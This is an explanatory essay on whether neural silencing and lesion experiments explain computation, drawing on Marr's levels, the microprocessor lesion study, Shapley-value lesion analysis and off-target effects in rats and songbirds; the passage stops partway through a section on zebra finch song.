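# Neural silencing and explanation: whether showing that a region is necessary reveals its computation

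## What a silencing experiment shows and what an explanation of a computation requires

Neural silencing is a family of methods for stopping the activity of chosen neurons, usually for a limited time, to see what an animal can still do. If a mouse that reliably picks the louder of two sounds starts guessing when a patch of its cortex is silenced, neuroscientists call that patch necessary for the task, meaning that the behaviour fails without it under the conditions tested. Much of the accepted knowledge about which brain regions serve which abilities comes from silencing and from lesions, which destroy tissue permanently.

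Neuroscientists also want to explain computations. A computation is a system's transformation of inputs into outputs, together with the steps (the algorithm) it uses to do this. Knowing that a region is necessary for a choice is some progress toward knowing how the brain makes it, but neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about how much. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where researchers delete components of language models and interpret the damage similarly.

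### Silencing neurons and measuring the deficit

*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews the methods as applied to auditory cortex, which processes sound. For a long time lesions were the main tool. The reversible methods differ mostly in speed. Drugs such as muscimol, which imitates the brain's inhibitory transmitter, take effect within minutes and can last from hours to days. A cooling probe lowers firing within several minutes, and recovery can take up to an hour. In chemogenetics, experimenters give neurons a gene for an engineered receptor and later a chemical that acts on it, which silences the neurons for minutes to hours. Optogenetics uses light-sensitive proteins instead of the receptor and works in milliseconds.

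Light can silence excitatory neurons in cortex directly, through proteins that move ions across the cell membrane and keep the cell from firing, or indirectly, by exciting local inhibitory neurons that then suppress their neighbours. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, compared eight variants of these methods in awake mice. Exciting inhibitory neurons cut the firing of nearby excitatory neurons by more than 80% at low laser power, while light-driven ion pumps, which act directly, needed roughly ten times as much power for a similar effect. Blue light fell to half its intensity about 0.135 mm to the side of the beam's centre, but activity dropped over roughly a millimetre because surrounding neurons lost input that they normally get from the silenced ones. After the light went off, neurons typically fired above their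 usual rate for a while. A report that a region was silenced for a given period is therefore only approximate about both the area and the timing.

The deficit is a difference between two conditions. In *Corticostriatal control of defense behavior in mice induced by auditory looming cues*, the experimenters injected muscimol slowly into the target region and tested behaviour 15 to 30 minutes later. As a control, they injected saline into the same regions and ran the same test. Both conditions include the effects of the needle, the fluid and the handling, so any difference between them can be attributed to the drug. In a hypothetical task where guessing gives 50%, a rat that chooses correctly on 80% of trials after saline and 55% after muscimol has lost 25 of the 30 percentage points by which it beat chance.

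Using light to silence neurons can make the comparison tighter, because the experimenter can switch them off on some trials and leave them alone on others. *Optogenetic Neuronal Silencing in Drosophila during Visual Processing* recommends this approach for fruit flies partly because each animal serves as its own control. But the light also warms tissue, and an animal that can see it may change strategy on those trials.

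A good control also tests which abilities the animal has kept. Slonina and colleagues describe mice that heard a regular series of tones and responded even when an expected tone was missing. With auditory cortex silenced, the mice stopped responding to missing tones but still licked when a tone sounded. They could still hear and lick, so the loss concerned something about rhythm or expectation. The choice of task also matters. Animals without a working auditory cortex do badly at telling rising from falling sweeps of pitch when both kinds of sweep cover the same frequencies. The deficit is mild when the frequencies overlap only in part, presumably because the animal can use the first or last pitch instead of the direction of the sweep.

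### Necessity in logic and in the laboratory

In logic, "necessary" and "sufficient" have strict meanings. On the standard theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, if the conditional "if P, then Q" is true, P is sufficient for Q and Q is necessary for P. For example, if Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk, so being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk and, equivalently, having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. A necessary condition in this sense need not explain anything, and Nellie's trunk does not make her an elephant. The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes conditions that give the reason why something happens from conditions that only give a reason for thinking that it did.

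In an essay for The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay illustrates necessity and sufficiency with the example of a bachelor. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, since a bachelor must also be an adult man. Knowing that someone is a bachelor is sufficient for knowing that he is unmarried, whatever else is true of him.

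In *The command neuron concept* (1978), Kupfermann and Weiss proposed a stricter definition of a command neuron, a single cell that sets off a whole behaviour. Many researchers at the time used the term for any neuron whose stimulation evoked some response. Kupfermann and Weiss wanted experimenters to record the neuron during the normal behaviour, then remove it and show that the stimulus no longer elicits the response (the necessary condition), then fire it in its normal pattern and show that the complete response occurs (the sufficient condition). Geneticists were already using the same two words for experiments that removed or added genes. By 2018 the phrase "necessary and sufficient" was appearing in some 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). Researchers still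 use the idea. *Connectomes*, a review of work on brain wiring diagrams, describes researchers silencing neurons in a simulated fly brain to test whether they are necessary.

Laboratory claims that something is necessary and sufficient leave out background conditions. Lindsay discusses the claim that a certain brainstem structure is necessary and sufficient for the cries of mice. The structure may be necessary, but activating it is not sufficient, because a cry also needs lungs and vocal cords. Researchers can reasonably leave lungs unmentioned, but such omissions are more serious inside the brain. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, differ from one situation to another, and an experimenter who activates area X and sees behaviour Y seldom knows what state the circuits between X and Y were in. A slightly different test of social behaviour could put a downstream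 region into another state, and a second laboratory would then reach a different conclusion about both the necessity and the sufficiency of the same neurons. Lindsay argues that many circumstances are *jointly* sufficient for a behaviour, no single one is sufficient alone, and neuroscientists almost never know the full set.

J. L. Mackie's 1965 account of causation fits the kind of necessity that silencing experiments show rather well. Mackie proposed that a cause is at least an "INUS condition": an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The brainstem structure, the lungs, the vocal cords and the right chemical state together produce a cry. Without the structure, this combination no longer does so. Some other combination might still produce a cry without the structure, but the silencing experiment did not test that possibility.

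Experiments on memory show that the effect of silencing a region can depend on which of its cells are silenced. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) collects results from the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which rodents need for remembering places. Lesions, drugs and light applied to the whole dentate gyrus tend to impair the forming of a memory but not its retrieval. Yet silencing only the 6% to 9% of its cells that had been active during learning impaired retrieval, while silencing a similar number of randomly chosen active cells did not. Possibly another part of the brain compensates when the whole dentate gyrus is off, whereas partial silencing leaves the dentate gyrus to handle retrieval without the cells it needs. Denny and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask under what conditions a region is necessary, rather than whether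 it is.

### The dispute over the words

Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, want biologists to stop using the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In logic, the phrase describes an equivalence that runs both ways. Any square has four equal sides and four equal angles, and any shape with those properties is a square. They argue that laboratory claims about genes and neurons don't express this kind of equivalence. For example, the fruit-fly gene *eyeless* is often described as necessary and sufficient for retinal development, though other genes are also needed.

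The critics quoted in Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* object most to the word "sufficient", especially in optogenetics. They argue that activating a neuron may be enough to trigger an effect without being enough to execute it. They propose replacing "necessary" and "sufficient" with "indispensable" and "inducing". They also think that requiring a neuron to be both necessary and sufficient has wrongly excluded some cells. Researchers have denied that the Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fishes and amphibians, is a command neuron because it fails this double test.

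The neuroscientist David Anderson and the geneticist Paul Sternberg defended the old usage in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (2019). They argue that the logicians' sense applies to defining a class of objects, such as squares, whereas geneticists use the words to summarise two experiments. "Necessary" means that removing the gene's function stopped the process; "sufficient" means that adding function produced the process in excess, or at a time or place where it does not normally occur. A gene can pass either test without passing the other. If several genes do the same job, for example, any one may be sufficient and none necessary. Biologists who call a gene sufficient also assume that background conditions are in place, and do not mean that its DNA would work alone in a test tube of water.

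They concede that neurons differ from genes in one respect. A geneticist removes and adds the same gene, but when a neuroscientist silences a population of neurons and later activates it, different cells within it may produce the two results. This could happen even with the single pair of neurons that commands feeding in the fruit fly, where activating one neuron might start a meal but stopping a meal might require silencing both. They therefore suggest writing "necessary and also sufficient, as a population".

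Anderson and Sternberg have the better case about the wording. A reader who knows the convention will not mistake a silencing result for a theorem, and "indispensable" would depend on the same unstated conditions as "necessary". But Yoshihara and Yoshihara's final recommendation still holds despite their reply. They recommend spelling out the limits of what each experiment suggests instead of relying on any short phrase.

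In their reply, Anderson and Sternberg call tests of necessity and sufficiency a first step, not a solution. They borrow James Watson's remark about a famous experiment on viruses, that such experiments "show you where to look". For example, researchers on the body's daily clock spent years studying genes and proteins that rose and fell with the clock but turned out to be mere readouts of it, until mutations exposed the *per* gene at its centre. It would have been very hard to tell the clock's mechanism from its outputs using recordings alone. Anderson and Sternberg also allow that a necessary part may play only a permissive role, like petrol in a car, as opposed to an instructive one. So although they defend the phrase, they do not claim that necessity amounts to explanation. Krakauer and colleagues, and Alex Gomez-Marin in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, go further and doubt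 that such results bring much understanding.

### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists usually turn to David Marr, who worked on vision in the 1970s, to describe what is still unexplained after someone has located the relevant region. Marr held that a full account of any information-processing system covers three levels. The first is the problem, meaning what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second is the algorithm, which covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The third is the implementation, the physical parts that carry out those steps.

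Marr's example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, which is the right operation because the order in which goods reach the till should not change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithm might be the one taught in school, adding digits from the right and carrying. The implementation might be gears or transistors, but a child with a pencil can run the same algorithm. The levels constrain one another only loosely. If cutting a wire inside the register stops it from producing totals, we learn that the wire is part of the implementation, but not whether the machine adds in decimal or binary.

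A necessity result in neuroscience also concerns only part of the implementation, because it identifies a part the behaviour depends on without describing how that part works. In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, van Bree (2023) argues that causal interventions identify a "causal boundary", the limits in space and time within which the mechanism probably lies. A mechanism in van Bree's sense must include both an algorithm and the specific parts that carry it out. If stimulation over one patch of cortex disrupts only the processing of word meanings, the patch is inside the boundary, but the experiment doesn't show how its neurons arrive at the meaning of "dog" rather than "cat".

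For contrast, van Bree describes a model of how monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. Neurons in one visual area signal motion to the left or to the right. A second area takes the difference between the two signals and adds it up over time (evidence accumulation), and when the sum reaches a threshold, the monkey moves its eyes. This has the form of an explanation, whether or not it is right about monkeys, because anyone can use it to predict what the animal should do if the dots change or an experimenter interferes with a step. The claim that an area is necessary supports only one such prediction, that the behaviour will fail again if the area is silenced again.

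This gap affects how real experiments are interpreted. In *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, Mace (2025) discusses a well-known set of experiments in which activating selected cells in the dentate gyrus gave mice a false fear of a harmless place. The experimenters concluded that the cells store the memory, but Mace counts at least six functions that fit the same results. The cells might store the whole memory or a part of it. They might hold an index to a memory kept in the cortex, keep similar memories apart, or fill in a memory from a fragment. Or they might only modulate other structures that carry out these functions. The results fit both storing a memory and indexing one stored elsewhere, even though the two accounts are incompatible.

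Silencing a region at different stages of a task can shorten such a list. Bernier and colleagues, whose work Mace discusses, silenced the dentate gyrus of mice either while the animals were learning to fear a place or when they later returned to it. Silencing during learning impaired the memory, but silencing on the return did not prevent retrieval. However, mice with the dentate gyrus silenced froze more than controls in a similar, harmless place they had never seen, which suggests a role in telling places apart.

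### Two designs for one necessary region

Slonina and colleagues list as an open question whether a deficit after silencing auditory cortex reflects the loss of processing done there or the loss of a relay station. An invented example shows why an ordinary necessity test cannot settle this, and what could.

A subject receives evidence in two halves of a trial and must report the sign of the total. On one trial the first half is worth +3 and the second −1, so the total is +2 and the correct answer is "positive". Two brain designs could produce this behaviour. In design A, a region U does the summing. It holds +3 after the first half, adds the −1, and sends out +2. In design B, a region upstream of U does the summing, and U only passes on the total at the end.

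| When U is silent | Design A (U sums) | Design B (U relays the total) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +2, right | +2, right |
| Whole trial | no total, chance | no total arrives, chance |
| First half only | −1, wrong | +2, right |
| Second half, including the report | no total, chance | no total arrives, chance |

Silencing U for the whole trial leaves both designs at chance. An experimenter would correctly conclude that U is necessary for the decision, but couldn't tell which algorithm is running. Silencing U only in the first half distinguishes the two. In design A, the +3 is never counted, U recovers in time for the −1, and the subject confidently gives the wrong answer. In design B, the upstream region keeps adding while U is silenced, U recovers by the time it has a total to pass on, and the subject answers from +2.

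Finer timing helps only if the trial is also suitable, as the last row shows. If the evidence had been +3 and then +1, early silencing would have left design A answering from +1 and design B from +4, and both answers would have been right. The experimenter needs trials on which the early and late evidence disagree, and can only know this by writing down both algorithms and working out where their answers would differ.

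The successful intervention also cannot distinguish A from every other design. In design C, U passes on each piece of evidence as it arrives, and a region downstream adds them up. Early silencing makes C answer from −1, as A does. To separate the two, the experimenter could insert a pause between the halves and silence U only during the pause. If U holds the running total in its ongoing activity, design A loses its +3 and answers from −1, while design C loses nothing and answers from +2. All of this assumes that U falls silent completely and recovers at once. The burst of extra firing that Li and colleagues saw after the light went off could raise or lower a running total.

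Experimenters have carried out timed silencing of this kind in rats that accumulate evidence, and models of the process continue to raise new pairs of mechanisms to tell apart. In *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences*, Brown, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 14,247 neurons in mice that ran down a virtual corridor, saw towers appear on either side, and had to turn toward the side with more. The neurons fired one after another along the corridor, and in some brain regions their activity fitted a model with two chains of neurons, one for each side. The chains might inhibit each other, or run independently and only receive opposite inputs. The neurons' responses to evidence cannot reliably distinguish these two versions, but in simulation, briefly exciting one neuron in the left chain with no towers in sight can. Activity further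 along the right chain falls if the chains inhibit each other and does not change if they are independent.

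## A microprocessor with its transistors removed one at a time

Nobody can check a silencing result in a rat against the right answer, because nobody knows which algorithm the rat's brain runs. With a machine that people designed, an experimenter can damage parts, draw the conclusions neuroscientists would draw from similar damage in an animal, and compare those conclusions with the engineers' diagrams.

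In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik proposed a test of this kind half in jest. He studied how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, but he thought they understood it less and less. A schoolteacher had once advised him to test a method on a problem whose solution he already knew, so he imagined biologists repairing a broken transistor radio.

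Some of these biologists would remove components from working radios one at a time. Others would shoot radios with metal particles and see which damage stopped the music. One researcher would discover a wire that the radio needed to play. The wire connected a long extendable object to the rest of the radio, so that object would be called the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would then show that the radio needed a graphite object and could play without the extendable one. The two laboratories would argue until somebody found a switch that determined which object the radio needed. Presumably the objects are aerials for different wavebands. Each laboratory is right that the radio needs its object at one position of the switch, but neither has learned that its object picks up radio waves.

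Lazebnik measured understanding by whether the biologists could repair the radio, and by this standard removing parts sometimes works. They can find and replace a single burnt-out component. But if several components are badly tuned, the biologists can't identify the fault from the components' appearance or connections. A repairman could still fix the radio, because a circuit diagram specifies what each component does in quantities that anyone trained can calculate with. Lazebnik complained mainly that biologists had no such quantitative language, and less that they removed parts.

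Brown (2014) moved the story to neuroscience in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few that have trouble only with their display, and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display but still doesn't know how it produces a picture. Researchers in an invented story fail because the author makes them fail, so the methods still had to be tried on a real machine.

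### Three games and 3,510 transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical version. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the wiring. The resulting diagram of 3,510 transistors was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the original games.

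A transistor in this chip is a switch whose input voltage controls whether current can flow between its other two terminals. A few transistors make a logic gate, and gates make larger units such as adders and registers, which are small stores for numbers. Together these units repeatedly fetch an instruction from memory, decode it and carry it out. Computer science undergraduates learn all this, so Jonas and Kording knew what a satisfying explanation of the chip would look like.

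Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours: Space Invaders, Donkey Kong and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls. For each game, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame on the screen.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
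| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

Each of 186 transistors, when removed, stopped only one of the three games. A neuroscientist who silenced a brain area and found that an animal lost one ability but kept two others would regard this as good evidence that the area was specialised for that ability. By the same reasoning, the chip has some transistors specialised for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders.

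The counts of necessary transistors are approximate. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on rather than removing it. A transistor stuck on can hold a shared wire at the wrong voltage and so disrupt a game that never needed that transistor. The counts may also leave out necessary transistors. A game that draws its first frame might crash a second later, so disabling some of the 1,565 apparently unnecessary transistors could have ruined a full game.

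### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording call their own lesion result "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding, that are not specific to any game. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that the transistors appear selective because they run generic operations that one program happens to use and another does not.

The chip's adder adds binary numbers column by column. When a column contains two 1s, it writes 0 and carries a 1 to the next column. Suppose that a fault in one transistor loses the carry out of the fourth column, and that Donkey Kong has to add 9 and 8 (1001 and 1000 in binary) while starting up. The chip gets 0001, or 1, instead of 10001, or 17, and the program goes wrong. If the other two games add only small numbers while starting, such as 3 and 4, they never need that carry and start normally. The experimenter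 would then record the transistor as necessary for Donkey Kong alone.

Donkey Kong does fail without the transistor under the conditions tested, but it is a mistake to treat that result as a description of what the transistor does. The transistor carries a 1 from the fourth column to the fifth, and an experimenter who knows this can predict that other programs needing this carry will also fail. Knowing only that the transistor is "for Donkey Kong" gives no useful way to predict what will happen to a fourth game. Testing hundreds of games would give a longer list of failures, but the list would make no sense to someone who sorted games by their aliens, ladders and barrels. What the failed games share is in their arithmetic, so the experimenter has to think of describing games as sequences of arithmetic operations.

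Analyses of recordings from the chip identified some of its real features, but none recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording showed five transistors whose switching depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none was directly related to that brightness. A statistical method that infers influence from the timing of signals correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method, which compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns, identified the chip's clock and the signal that marks reading from or writing to memory.

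### The case for studying behaviour first

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) uses the chip to argue that examining a circuit isn't enough to identify the steps of its computation, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour and one circuit can serve several behaviours. A list of necessary and sufficient conditions for a behaviour can also fall far short of the rules someone would need to program a robot to do the same thing. Neuroscientists often cover this gap with what Krakauer and colleagues call filler verbs, such as "mediates" or "underlies", which only repeat the experimental result in words that sound more explanatory.

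Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to analyse the task and the behaviour first, propose an algorithm, and only then look for the neurons that carry it out. Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm in which signals from each ear travel along delay lines to a row of detectors, and a detector responds only when both signals reach it together. If a sound reaches the left ear a ten-thousandth of a second early, the detector that responds is the one whose left-hand line adds that much extra delay, and its place in the row gives the direction. Physiologists later found delay lines and detectors of this kind in the owl. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that staining and recording alone would have led anyone to such a rich account.

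They also describe a case in which silencing was more informative because earlier experiments had suggested a hypothesis that its result could bear on. People with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they lose cells that make the transmitter dopamine, and drugs that raise dopamine partly restore their speed. This shows that the loss causes slowness, but not why it causes slowness in particular. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that the disease changes how they balance effort against accuracy, which weakens their motivation to move fast. Other researchers then found cells in the mouse striatum, a structure deep in the brain, whose activity tracked how vigorously the animals moved. When they suppressed those cells, the mice moved less vigorously.

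In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin goes further and writes that "to intervene is not to explain". On this view, a claim of sufficiency mostly describes what an experimenter can do to produce a behaviour, and a claim of necessity describes what the experimenter has to remove to block it. Neither explains how the animal normally produces the behaviour. Gomez-Marin also complains that many experiments test only whether an intervention will make some difference. The alternative is to build a model that itself behaves, which is much harder than switching a circuit on and off.

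The chip strongly supports the negative half of this argument, since all 3,510 lesions together did not reveal the adder. It gives less support to the positive half, that studying behaviour would have done better. Krakauer and colleagues imagine an engineer who studies the positions and colours of the figures on the screen, the scoring and the responses to the joystick, and then asks how the chip meets these needs. However, the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, and a very different processor could run a translated version. Someone could therefore work out how barrels roll by studying the play without learning whether the machine adds in binary.

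The owl example has a similar limit. Gerbils also locate sounds along the left-right axis, but they use a different algorithm. Researchers needed both an analysis of the problem and evidence from the gerbil's auditory system to establish this. Krakauer and colleagues accept that circuit work should feed back into theories of behaviour, and they call for several kinds of explanation side by side. This leaves a more modest point about lesions, that the idea of an adder has to come from somewhere else before a lesion can test it.

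The same manipulation can also reveal more when experimenters measure something other than behaviour. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) also disturbed single transistors in the 6502, but compared the states of the other transistors with those in an undisturbed run, ignoring whether a game started. Over the first 128 half-cycles of the chip's clock, about 300 of some 36,000 pairs of transistors were causally related. Jonas and Kording's test could not have produced a map of which transistors drive which others, because it recorded only whether each game started. Such a map is a reasonable start on a circuit diagram, although it does not identify any group of transistors as an adder.

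### Isolating one operation

Jonas and Kording concede that their lesions might have been more meaningful if the experiment had isolated a single function, perhaps by making the processor repeat the same mathematical operation at every step. Starting a game uses many operations at once, and a blank screen doesn't show which one failed.

One column of the adder is enough to show how isolation would help. Here the experimenter controls the two input digits and reads both the carry and the digit written in the column. The carry transistor is damaged as before.

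| Digits added | Working adder | Adder that loses the carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | carry 0, write 0 | carry 0, write 0 |
| 0 + 1 | carry 0, write 1 | carry 0, write 1 |
| 1 + 0 | carry 0, write 1 | carry 0, write 1 |
| 1 + 1 | carry 1, write 0 | carry 0, write 0 |

The damaged adder makes a mistake only when both digits are 1, and only in the carry. An experimenter who saw this could say what the transistor contributes, not just that adding needs it. This is still a lesion experiment, but it is informative because the experimenter chose the inputs, looked at each output separately and compared the errors with a rule for adding.

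But the experimenter had to know a good deal to set up the test, including which wires carry the digits and that voltages stand for binary numbers. Jonas and Kording similarly write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They also doubt that neuroscientists can often isolate an operation this way, because even a simple laboratory task usually requires attention, perception and movement together.

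### What an intervention already explains

Some philosophers would say that Gomez-Marin draws the line between intervening and explaining too sharply. *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) describes a family of theories on which a cause must make a difference to its effect, compared with some suitable alternative. According to Kästner's *The Interventionist View*, Woodward's own theory also holds that scientific explanations rest on the relations that manipulation reveals. On this view, to explain an outcome is to say how it would have differed if something else had been different. A lesion result has this form. Donkey Kong started, but it would not have if this transistor had been jammed.

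Carl Craver, a philosopher who thinks that neuroscience explains by describing mechanisms, also relies on interventions. In Craver's account, a part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing the part changes the activity and starting the activity changes the part. The carry transistor can pass both tests for Donkey Kong, and it should, since it is one of the parts that run the game. A part can belong to a mechanism without being specialised for it. Siegel and Craver defend mechanistic explanation against criticisms by Woodward and Michael Rescorla, but they regard it as a temptation to treat the mechanistic and interventionist theories as rivals.

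An intervention can change things other than cells or transistors. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychologists explain what people perceive and do by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered their psychological states. A step in an algorithm can therefore be part of an interventionist explanation, provided that someone has proposed the algorithm.

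On this account a necessity result explains something, though usually not much, because it shows what would have happened otherwise in only one case. With the rule for adding, a researcher can work out the result for every pair of numbers and, given the wiring, predict the effect of each fault. The dispute with Gomez-Marin is then largely about how much researchers can learn from single comparisons. The chip suggests they can't learn very much, because Jonas and Kording had 10,530 comparisons, one for each transistor in each game, and these did not reveal how the chip works.

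In *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, Hommel (2019) complains that many supposed mechanisms only name an active brain area. He adopts William Bechtel's stricter definition, on which a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The game lesions identify some of the chip's parts, and the map of 300 pairs shows something of their organisation. An experimenter would need something like the controlled test of the adder to identify the operations.

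### Are brains too different from chips?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are far more redundant and plastic than chips, and say that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But redundancy and plasticity mostly make lesions harder to interpret. If a silenced region has a backup, its contribution will not show up as a deficit, and if other regions gradually take over from a destroyed one, the deficit will depend on when the experimenter looks. The chip is also deterministic and has one physical type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording could reach every part of it. If a method fails under these conditions, we need some special reason to expect it to succeed in cortex.

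Lesions may locate functions more reliably in brains than in the 6502. The 6502 is a general-purpose processor, designed so that the same parts serve every program, while Jonas and Kording grant that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation. Neuroscientists also usually silence a whole population of neurons, which is more like disabling an entire unit of a processor than one transistor. The Donkey Kong mistake is probably less likely for a region close to the ears or eyes than for one that many tasks share. But even a lesion that points to the right part does not reveal the algorithm. Jonas and Kording similarly say that removing a whole graphics chip could roughly separate functions without amounting to understanding.

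### Removing parts in combination

When parts are redundant, a different remedy is to remove several together. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares the problem to judging the members of an orchestra. If one string player leaves, the others cover for the loss, so someone who removed the players one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much. Everyone would notice if the whole string section left.

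In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied Jonas and Kording's problem in a system small enough for this approach. They evolved a network of 19 artificial neurons and 51 connections to play Space Invaders. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. Unlike the chip, the network played whole games, so a lesion could raise or lower its score rather than only stop the game.

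They first removed neurons and connections one at a time. Cutting a connection from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage. But removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that one, hardly changed the score. By the usual reasoning, the connection is necessary even though the neuron it belongs to is not.

Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and it inhibits itself through a self-connection. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut only the self-connection, neuron 0 became overactive and the player sat still and got shot. When they also cut the input from −4, nothing drove neuron 0 strongly enough to win out over the other neurons, and play recovered. Neuroscientists first saw this kind of recovery in cats and call it a Sprague effect: a second lesion partly or completely reverses the damage done by a first. The artificial network had no plasticity, so competition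 between its parts was enough to produce the effect.

To score each part fairly, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It averages what a part adds to the performance over all the orders in which the parts could join the group. A simplified version with just the two connections, counting normal play as 1 and freezing as 0, goes like this:

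| Self-connection | Input from −4 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Cut | Intact | 0 |
| Intact | Cut | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

With both connections cut, performance is 1. Restoring the self-connection first leaves it at 1, and it stays there when the input is restored. Restoring the input first lowers performance to 0, and restoring the self-connection then brings it back to 1. Averaged over the two orders, the self-connection contributes +½ and the input −½. In the intact network, cutting only the self-connection lowers performance by 1, while cutting only the input changes nothing, so the input looks irrelevant even though it causes the drop. In the full analysis, too, the self-connection had a high positive value and the input a large negative one. Neuron 0, which had looked dispensable, was the most influential neuron.

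The number of measurements such an analysis needs grows very quickly. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) explains that fully accounting for one of *k* pathways through a network requires measuring its effect with every combination of the others switched on or off, which gives 2^(*k*−1) cases. For 51 connections, that is about a million billion cases per connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead sampled 1,000 orders and tested around 70,000 distinct combinations of lesions. No one could test that many in an animal, so they suggest running the combinations in simulated brains and testing the most informative predictions in real ones.

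*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to networks whose output is more than a single number. For a network that generates pictures of faces, a unit's contribution becomes an array the same shape as the pictures, showing where the unit's presence changes the image. This comes closer to describing what a unit does than a share of a game score, but it still describes the unit's effect on the output, not the steps that produced that effect.

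Fakhar and Hilgetag state explicitly that the Shapley value does not reveal what computation a part performs. They used it to pick out two of their network's 51 connections for closer study. They then worked out why the player froze by following the wiring and activity of four neurons, which they could do because they already knew that neuron 0 meant doing nothing.

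## Deficits that recover in songbirds, rats and monkeys

Losing one part can unbalance a brain, as it unbalanced Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network, but the brain can also correct the imbalance over hours or days. This complicates silencing experiments, because silencing an area can abolish an ability that the area does not produce, and an animal can keep an ability after losing an area that normally contributes to it.

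### A skill that survived a lesion but not a drug

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice for water, usually with 700 milliseconds between the presses. Each rat settled on its own sequence of paw movements to fill the interval and repeated it precisely. The same laboratory had already found that trained rats could still perform their sequences after lesions of motor cortex, the part of cortex most closely associated with controlling movement. Those rats first returned to the lever 5 to 10 days after surgery.

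Muscimol had the opposite effect from the lesions. Otchy and colleagues injected it into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side opposite the preferred paw, and began testing an hour and a half later. The rats' paw movements lost their usual form, and they produced the right interval much less often. With larger doses, two of the rats managed only a few single presses and earned no rewards. The standard injections disrupted the skill even though they reached far less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. Exciting motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, although the same light did not make a resting rat move.

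The team found the discrepancy by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, and decided to destroy that part completely to see whether the effect would be the same. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it had not performed the task since the damage.

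The lack of practice matters because animals often recover from brain damage by relearning a task with their remaining tissue. These rats had no chance to relearn the lever sequence. They also returned to their own individual paw movements, which would be unlikely if another area had learned the task from scratch. Otchy and colleagues think that structures below the cortex were running the sequence all along, and that the sudden change in input from motor cortex disrupted them. For the rats this is partly conjecture, because the team could not record from the circuits that store the skill, which nobody had yet identified.

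### How a finch loses its song and gets it back

Songbirds were better suited to finding the cause, because researchers had already mapped the circuit that controls their song. An adult male zebra finch sings a learned courtship song, a short series of syllables in a fixed order. An area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and destroying it on both sides turns the adult's song into something like the babbling of a young bird. HVC gets excitatory input from a smaller area called Nif.

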